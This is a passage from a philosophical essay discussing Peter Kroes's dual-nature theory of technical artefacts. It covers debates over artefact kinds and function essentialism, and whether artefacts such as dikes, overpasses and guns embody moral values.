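In the third chapter of the 2012 book, on proper functions and artefact kinds, Kroes proposes a theory of kinds meant to do justice to the dual nature of artefacts. In 2010 he held that a design's structure and function together define the kind. He did not apply this view to his three cases, but it seems to handle them. The coin can turn a screw, but it realises the design of a coin. The broken television realises the design of a television, though a little imperfectly.

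Franssen and Kroes (2014) are more specific in *Artefact kinds, ontological criteria and forms of mind-dependence*, where their example is the "Pasha Seatimer grand modèle automatique Cartier watch". As Juvshik quotes them, this kind consists of the things that have all the structural characteristics of such a watch and that people designed and made to have this structure. Their history, including that somebody made them for a specific use, is essential to them. So even a perfect watch would not belong to the kind if it came together by accident.

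Taken literally, the definition is too strict about broken things. A watch with a snapped spring lacks one of the structural characteristics, so it would no longer belong to the kind, and there would be no malfunctioning watches of that kind. The history requirement suggests a revision. The definition could require that people made the watch to have the structure, but allow it to have lost some of that structure since.

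Juvshik counts this paper among the many works committed to function essentialism, the view that artefacts are essentially functional objects. He splits the view into two claims:

- **Artefacts:** every artefact has some function.
- **Kinds:** for every artefact kind *K*, there is a function that all and only members of *K* have.

Juvshik counters the first claim with doodles from a dull meeting, sandcastles, and a triangle that someone cuts out of cardboard for no further purpose. Kroes can reply that he is writing only about technical artefacts, but Juvshik expects this reply and thinks it achieves little. If technical artefacts are just the artefacts that have functions, it is trivial that they have functions, and it doesn't follow that they have them essentially. Juvshik suggests that a particular chair could have been purely a marker of status and still have been a chair. This is not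 much of an objection to Kroes's choice of subject, but it means Kroes needs a separate argument for including function in the definition of a kind.

Doubts about this also came from Delft. In 2009, Houkes and Vermaas denied that functions could be the basis of an account of artefacts, and suggested characterising artefacts as objects embedded in use plans. They also considered defining artefacts as things people produce, but found that this definition did not easily distinguish one kind of artefact from another.

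Juvshik objects to the second claim because different kinds can share a function. Chairs and stools each seat one person, and a two-pronged cork puller does the same job as a corkscrew without being one. Making the function more specific doesn't help much. If chairs are for seating one person with back support, then some barstools count as chairs, while a Roman curule seat doesn't because it has no back.

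A theory that defines kinds partly by structure can handle most of these examples. The corkscrew has a spiral and the cork puller has prongs, so they can belong to different kinds even if their functions are identical. Juvshik objects that such theories avoid the problem by replacing ordinary kinds with very narrow ones. The philosopher Crawford Elder accepts that "corkscrew" is not an artefact kind, although the winged corkscrew is one. Juvshik finds this too revisionary, because function essentialism was attractive as an account of everyday kinds like chairs and watches.

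The complaint has force against Kroes because his own examples are everyday kinds. If the definition of "television set" includes any detailed structure, it will exclude either sets with a glass tube or sets with a flat panel. If it includes almost none, it again depends mainly on function, and Juvshik's objection about chairs and stools applies again. Kroes could say that narrow kinds, such as a particular model of watch, fall within broader ones, and that structure matters more as kinds get narrower. This is plausible, but it means giving up on a single definition that works for both screwdrivers and Cartier watches.

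Objects that belong to a kind but lack its function are harder for Kroes to deal with, because adding a structural requirement to a definition leaves the functional one in place. Bloom describes someone who builds a boat but intends it never to go in the water. We would still call it a boat because it has everything else we expect of one, although its maker did not intend it for transport. If Juvshik is right about this, not every φ-er is for φ-ing, and Kroes's starting assumption is false. Kroes knew of a similar problem with model boats, but set it aside because he thought it controversial whether they are real boats. That reason does not apply to Bloom's boat, which can be full-sized and seaworthy.

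In a reply that Juvshik discusses, Simon Evnine says the boat has the function of carrying people and goods because it is a boat, and a second function of being for show because its maker wanted that. On his view, the second suppresses the first without removing it. Juvshik answers that the maker could rightly tell anyone who launched it, "That's not what my boat is for!" He admits that the rebuke carries less weight once somebody else owns the boat, which suggests that its force comes partly from ownership rather than from the boat's function. Kroes could add that if the builder followed an ordinary boat design, that design already includes a function, whatever the builder intended. Bloom's example therefore doesn't clearly refute Kroes's view, although Kroes has to let the design take priority over the maker's intention.

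### Whether these kinds are real

Many philosophers have held that a real kind must be independent of minds. Gold, for example, would be gold even if nobody had ever thought about it. If Kroes is right that artefacts depend on human intentions, kinds such as screwdrivers might seem to be only a convenient way of sorting things.

The Stanford Encyclopedia places Franssen and Kroes among philosophers who stress analogies between artefact kinds and natural kinds, and attributes this approach to a fear that artefact kinds would otherwise not be real. Franssen and Kroes's definition of the watch helps with that fear. Someone's intentions had to play a part in making the watch, but that is now a fact about the past, so no change of opinion can remove the watch from its kind. On Schyfter's account, a change of practice could remove it.

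Elder goes further and tries to make artefact kinds independent of minds. In his view, floor lamps form a kind because people copy their shape from earlier lamps that worked, much as cats' whiskers pass from one generation to the next. The intentions of any one craftsman hardly matter. Neckties are not a kind on this view, because they do not seem to have a proper function. Kroes cannot accept Elder's view without giving up the role of function assignments.

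Thomasson's answer suits Kroes better. She denies that a kind must be independent of minds to be real. *Antirealism and Artefact Kinds* supports her in a different way. It examines metaphysical, epistemological and semantic arguments against the reality of artefact kinds and finds that none of them clearly separates artefacts from natural kinds.

Thomas Reydon, whom the encyclopedia also discusses, notes that many philosophers of science now judge natural kinds by whether they support inferences and explanations. The narrow kinds do rather well by that test. A watchmaker who knows the exact model of a watch can predict which spare parts will fit and what is likely to wear out. She can infer much less about an object's structure if she knows only that it is a chair, so the kinds that Juvshik finds too esoteric may be better candidates for real kinds than broad ones like chairs.

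## Do artefacts have moral significance of their own, and how have critics answered the book?

If people's purposes help make an artefact what it is, perhaps we can judge the artefact by those purposes. Kroes takes this up in the book's last chapter, where he asks whether artefacts themselves can be good or bad because of their influence on people's lives. He concludes that they have inherent moral significance.

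Traditional ethics rules out such a view because it judges only agents and their actions. In the 2014 collection *The Moral Status of Technical Artefacts*, Kroes and Verbeek explain that on this approach it is a category mistake to call a gun bad or a speed bump good. Calling the gun neutral is the same mistake, because something that can't be judged morally can't be morally neutral either.

### From purposes to moral judgement

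In their introduction, Kroes and Verbeek sketch one way to get from the dual nature of artefacts to their moral significance:

1. A technical artefact is more than a material object, because human intentions help to make it a technical artefact.
2. We therefore cannot separate the artefact from the ends and values of intentional human action.
3. So moral judgement can apply to the artefact itself, on the basis of those values, as well as to its use.

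The first step relies on Kroes's accounts of function and kind, so doubts about those accounts apply to it too. If Bloom's boat is a boat even though its builder never meant it to sail, then an artefact can lack the purpose we would expect to judge it by.

The second step shows less than it seems to. Every technical artefact may have an end, but a corkscrew's is to open bottles, which hardly anyone would call a moral matter. So either some artefacts have no moral significance, or all of them have it in a very weak sense.

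The third step is the hardest because it requires an account of when a maker's values become values of the thing. If somebody builds a bomb but misunderstands the chemistry so badly that it could never go off, we would condemn him, but it's not obvious that anything is morally wrong with the bomb.

### Which kind of value?

Kroes worked on the moral significance of artefacts with his Delft colleague Ibo van de Poel. In *Can Technology Embody Values?*, Van de Poel and Kroes (2014) examine whether engineers can build moral values into products, as a method called value sensitive design assumes. They argue against the neutrality thesis, which holds that technical artefacts cannot embody moral values. The American gun lobby's slogan that people, not guns, kill people expresses the same idea.

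The thesis is ambiguous because values differ in two ways that the philosopher G. E. Moore did not separate. Something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable only as a means. A value is intrinsic if it depends only on the thing's own properties, and extrinsic if it depends partly on the thing's relations to other things. Your mother's wedding ring can be valuable for its own sake because it was hers, so its value is both final and extrinsic.

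Defenders of neutrality admit that tools are useful, so they don't dispute that artefacts have instrumental value. Van de Poel and Kroes doubt that instrumental value is really a value. They assume that when something is valuable, people have reason to respond to it positively, for example by admiring or protecting it. But the fact that a knife is good for cutting gives someone a reason to use it only if she has a reason to cut something, and that reason doesn't come from the knife.

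Intrinsic final value does not help explain the moral significance of artefacts either. An artefact's function is a relation to people, so any intrinsic value would have to come from its physical properties alone, and philosophers generally assume that physical objects have no such value. If moral significance depends on function, the book's term "inherent" therefore cannot mean intrinsic in Moore's sense. It has to mean that the significance comes with being this artefact and does not depend on anyone using it well or badly.

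That leaves extrinsic final value, but the ring and the guillotine that killed Louis XVI are the wrong sort of examples. Their value comes from what happened to them, whereas value sensitive design is about the value designers put in. Van de Poel and Kroes therefore adapt the philosopher Jonathan Dancy's distinction between features that generate a value and features that only help or prevent them from doing so. An artefact embodies a value if its designed properties generate it. Whether anyone realises that value in practice also depends on the circumstances of use.

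### Dikes, knives and bridges

A sea dike keeps the land behind it from flooding. Engineers design dikes to safety requirements, some of them legal, and Van de Poel and Kroes think we can hardly separate the dike's function from the safety of the people living there. A knife, by contrast, may help to keep someone healthy by cutting bread, but health is not part of its function and ordinary knives are not designed for health. A hygrometer can protect paintings in a museum, but its function is only to measure humidity.

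The contrast is less firm than it looks. We could describe the dike's function as holding back water. Safety would then be a further end, as health is for the knife. We could also describe a surgeon's scalpel as a tool for healing. So it would be risky to rest the whole case on how we word a function.

Fortunately for Van de Poel and Kroes, they don't need the value to be part of the function. A chemical plant is for producing chemicals, but its designers can also design it to be safe. Their final proposal is that an artefact *x* embodies a value *G* if:

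1. the properties that designers gave *x* enable it, in the right conditions, to bring about *G* or help to do so; and
2. these properties do so because the designers were working towards *G*.

They offer this as a sufficient condition and leave open whether it is necessary. Like Kroes's theory of function, the condition combines an intention with a physical capacity. It also deals with the useless bomb. We may admire pacemakers because they save lives, but if one were so badly designed that it tended to kill its wearer, we could admire only its designers' intentions.

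The most discussed example involves a bad value, racism. According to the political theorist Langdon Winner, the city builder Robert Moses made the overpasses on the Long Island parkways very low so that buses could not take black New Yorkers to the beaches. Historians dispute the story, but Van de Poel and Kroes accept it for the sake of argument. They argue that the overpasses embodied racism because keeping people from the beaches, though not the overpasses' function, was an intended side effect that the structures could produce.

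A second parkway might have equally low overpasses, built that way only to save money. They would stop the same buses, but on this proposal we would have no grounds for saying that they embody racism. This is consistent with the rest of Kroes's philosophy, in which a perfect watch that came together by accident would not be a watch of that kind. But bus passengers would be affected in the same way by both parkways, which suggests that embodied value is only part of what we want to know when we judge a bridge.

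### An artefact with values is not a moral agent

The French sociologist Bruno Latour observed that a speed bump can enforce a speed limit much as a police officer does, and concluded that artefacts can be agents of morality. Brey (2014), in *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, objects that we expect moral agents to tell right from wrong and hold them responsible for what they do. A speed bump can't deliberate, and nobody blames it. Brey prefers to call artefacts "moral factors", meaning parts of an arrangement that have moral implications.

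The dual nature argument doesn't need artefacts to be agents. A dike can embody the value of safety because its designers gave it that purpose. The argument also differs from Brey's proposal, which counts natural objects among the possible moral factors. A sandbank that happens to protect a village could be a moral factor in Brey's sense, but it could not embody safety as a dike does.

### Where is the value?

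Joseph Pitt, a philosopher at Virginia Tech, thinks that even this attributes too much to artefacts. In Pitt (2014), *"Guns Don't Kill, People Kill"*, he defines values as what motivates people to bring about the states of affairs they prefer. Artefacts have no motives, so it makes little sense to say that they have values. If Moses was prejudiced, his prejudice may explain why the overpasses are low, but it belongs to him and not to the overpasses.

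Pitt asks anyone who thinks artefacts contain values to point to them. A drawing of an overpass contains one number for its height and another for the depth of the roadbed, and he sees no principled way to call the first a human value and the second merely engineering. He doesn't find values in the finished bridge either, since it consists of stones and pavement, and values can't be weighed as those materials can.

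Kroes can reply that this test would also rule out functions. Nobody can point to a screwdriver's function in a drawing of it, because a function is partly a relation to people. Pitt might accept that consequence, but he also holds the people who design and make a machine responsible for its proper function, which would fail the same test.

He puts more weight on a second argument. Management, design teams and marketing departments all make decisions in developing a product, and every decision involves values. Even if artefacts embodied values, there would be too many to say which ones, or whose. An F-16 fighter delights the crowd when it flies over a football game at his university, but it can also kill, and people decide which it does.

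The second condition in Van de Poel and Kroes's proposal helps here, because it counts only values that explain why the designed properties can do what they do. Presumably no one designed the F-16 to delight football crowds, so the pilots realise that value but the aircraft does not embody it. An artefact can still embody several conflicting values, as when a car's designers work for safety, low cost and speed together. Pitt's "so what?" has some force in such cases, since a list of embodied values does not tell us whether the car is good.

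He also suspects that people deny that artefacts are morally neutral to escape responsibility. When brakes fail, he says, either the owner neglected them or somebody made, fitted or inspected them badly, and blaming the machine is absurd. But Kroes's view doesn't shift blame from people to things. If anything, it makes designers more responsible, because they put the value into the artefact.

The remaining dispute is whether "the overpass embodies racism" adds anything to "Moses was a racist and his overpass stops buses". Van de Poel and Kroes think it does, because it gives us reason to disapprove of the overpass as well as of Moses. Pitt can say that a motive and an effect are enough to explain our disapproval. That is a fair point, but we could also describe a screwdriver by saying only that somebody intended it to drive screws and that it does. If we find it useful to say that the screwdriver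 has a function, we have a similar reason to say that the overpass embodies a value.

### Influence that nobody designed

Kroes and Verbeek retell an old Chinese story about a gardener who carries water up from a well in his arms. A traveller recommends a simple lever that would do the work. The gardener knows about such devices but is ashamed to use them, because his teacher taught him that whoever uses machines develops a machine heart. He objects to what using the lever would do to him, though he has nothing against watering vegetables and presumably nobody designed the lever to have that effect.

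An account based on designers' purposes has trouble with this kind of influence. Tollon (2021), in *Artifacts and affordances*, gives the example of the microwave oven, which made frozen meals for one quick and easy, and so made eating alone more convenient and attractive. Tollon also thinks that remotely operated drones change what people count as courage in war. Soldiers used to need physical courage to act on their moral courage in battle, but a drone operator can refuse an immoral order without being anywhere near the enemy.

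Tollon, agreeing with the philosopher Michael Klenk, objects that Van de Poel and Kroes's account does not allow an artefact's values to change and that it requires us to find out what designers intended, which may be difficult.

The second objection is that it can be hard in practice to tell which value an artefact embodies, as Moses's overpasses show. Van de Poel and Kroes suggest that we can often identify this value by seeing which value people realise when they use the artefact properly. That would work for a dike. But low overpasses stop buses whatever the builder had in mind, so the test cannot distinguish a racist design from one meant to save money. Kroes already accepts that the function of an ancient tool may be lost for good if all evidence of its makers' intentions has vanished, and he could say the same about values.

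Kroes has more difficulty accounting for changes in use. If a racetrack installs speed bumps to make driving more difficult, Van de Poel and Kroes say that the bumps still embody traffic safety, although the drivers don't realise it. That is plausible if the bumps are used this way for an afternoon, but less plausible after fifty years. Houkes and Vermaas could treat the people who worked out the new use as designers. Kroes can't do this as easily, because the 2014 chapter assumes that designers' intentions, not users', make an object a member of its kind, and refers to his book for the details.

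In 2020, Klenk proposed basing embodied values on affordances instead. In ecological psychology, where the term originated, an affordance is a possibility for action that something offers. An artefact can encourage some actions and discourage others whatever its designers wanted, even before anyone uses it. Tollon adopts the approach but finds Klenk's version insufficient. He wants to ask whether an affordance is meaningful, and to grade affordances by their force.

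This works well for the two parkways, since both sets of overpasses discourage the same journeys. But it has the same problem as Cummins-style functions. A kitchen knife affords slicing bread, opening parcels and stabbing people, and we need some way to decide which of these count. Tollon tries to provide one with his grading. Affordances also don't require a maker, since a cliff affords falling. If affordances alone were enough for moral significance, the dual nature of artefacts would be irrelevant to it.

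Kroes could accept affordances as an account of how artefacts influence people and keep his own account for the values that designers build in. But this would leave a gap in the book's argument, because he asked about artefacts' influence on human life, and an answer based on their dual nature explains that influence only where someone intended it.

### Why two natures?

Published reviews of the book are hard to find, and the fullest criticisms of its premise address the Delft programme that led to it. In his 2002 commentary, Mitcham praised the programme but questioned every important word in its title. He suggested "engineered artifacts" instead of "technical artifacts", which he thought was redundant because people make all artefacts by some technique. He preferred "character" to "nature" because none of the historical meanings of "nature" seemed to fit. He also asked why there should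 be only two natures, when an artefact has physical, chemical, structural and dynamic characteristics on one side and intentions, functions, uses and adaptations on the other.

The book largely meets the first complaint, because Kroes says that his main concern is what modern engineers design and produce. On the number of natures, Kroes can answer that he sorts properties only by whether we can describe them without saying what the object is for. Mass and chemical composition then belong together, however much they differ. Moral value needn't be a third nature either, since Van de Poel and Kroes explain it using the same two elements as function.

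Mitcham also worried that the two natures might be a leftover from Descartes's division between mind and body, and so open to the same familiar objections. The wedding ring suggests that they need not be. It is a piece of gold and it was your mother's, but nobody concludes that it consists of two substances. In the same way, a screwdriver can be made of steel and be for driving screws. This makes the thesis easier to defend, but it also makes "dual nature" a somewhat inflated term for a physical object with an important relation to people.

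### Does matter drop out?

Vaccari (2011), in *Artifact Dualism, Materiality, and the Hard Problem of Ontology*, argues that the Delft programme is dualist and, worse, that it neglects the material half of its subject. His paper appeared online about five months before Kroes's book. He values the programme's work on how people describe and reason about artefacts, but says it treats matter only as a limit on which functions we may ascribe to them.

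One of Vaccari's examples is a 2006 paper in which Houkes and Meijers tested two existing theories of what artefacts are. They required a theory to support reasoning from function to structure and back, and neither did. Lynne Baker, who had developed one of the theories, replied that such reasoning depends on the particular function, so a general theory of what artefacts are could not be expected to yield it. Vaccari agrees with her, and sees the test as judging a theory about the world by standards that belong to a theory of knowledge.

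Vaccari's main target is the theory of use plans, because an artefact's physical capacity enters the theory as something a person believes the artefact has. In 2009 Vermaas published a version without those beliefs, which requires that the artefact actually have the capacity. Vaccari replies that designers select an object only because they believe it has the capacity, so the theory is still about beliefs. This reply seems wrong, because a bridge that cannot carry a lorry fails Vermaas's requirement for that capacity, whatever its designers believed.

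Kroes is less open to the charge than Houkes and Vermaas. He separates theories of justified belief about functions from theories of what it is to have a function, and he includes physical suitability in both. He also holds that structure helps to define an artefact's kind and is not only a limit.

But Kroes treats structure mainly as whatever serves a function, and Vaccari objects more broadly that artefacts also have uses and effects nobody planned. Text messaging, for example, began as a minor extra on mobile phones. Vaccari considers a rival keyboard layout much more effective than QWERTY, but QWERTY survives because an established technology is very hard to replace. Other technologies do unintended damage that outweighs their intended benefit.

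None of this refutes a theory of what a keyboard is, since such a theory doesn't have to explain why people keep buying the old ones, but it is more of a problem for the moral argument. Van de Poel and Kroes mention that cars pollute because of how engineers design them, although nobody intends the pollution. They reasonably set such properties aside, because they needed only some examples of embodied value to refute the neutrality thesis. But pollution is among the first things many people would consider when deciding whether cars are good or bad.

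It is also unclear what intentions are in Kroes's theory, a question Masolo and Sanfilippo (2020) raised in *Technical Artefact Theories* when they compared the theory formally with others. If intentions are states of a designer's mind, then a screwdriver whose designer has died depends on something that no longer exists. Kroes can say that the dependence is historical, like a ring's having belonged to your mother. An airliner is a harder case, since probably no single engineer ever had the whole design in mind. The intention might instead be what the design documents specify, which a team can share and which can outlive all its members. But a specification is neither a physical structure nor a state of anyone's mind, so Kroes would have to explain what it is.
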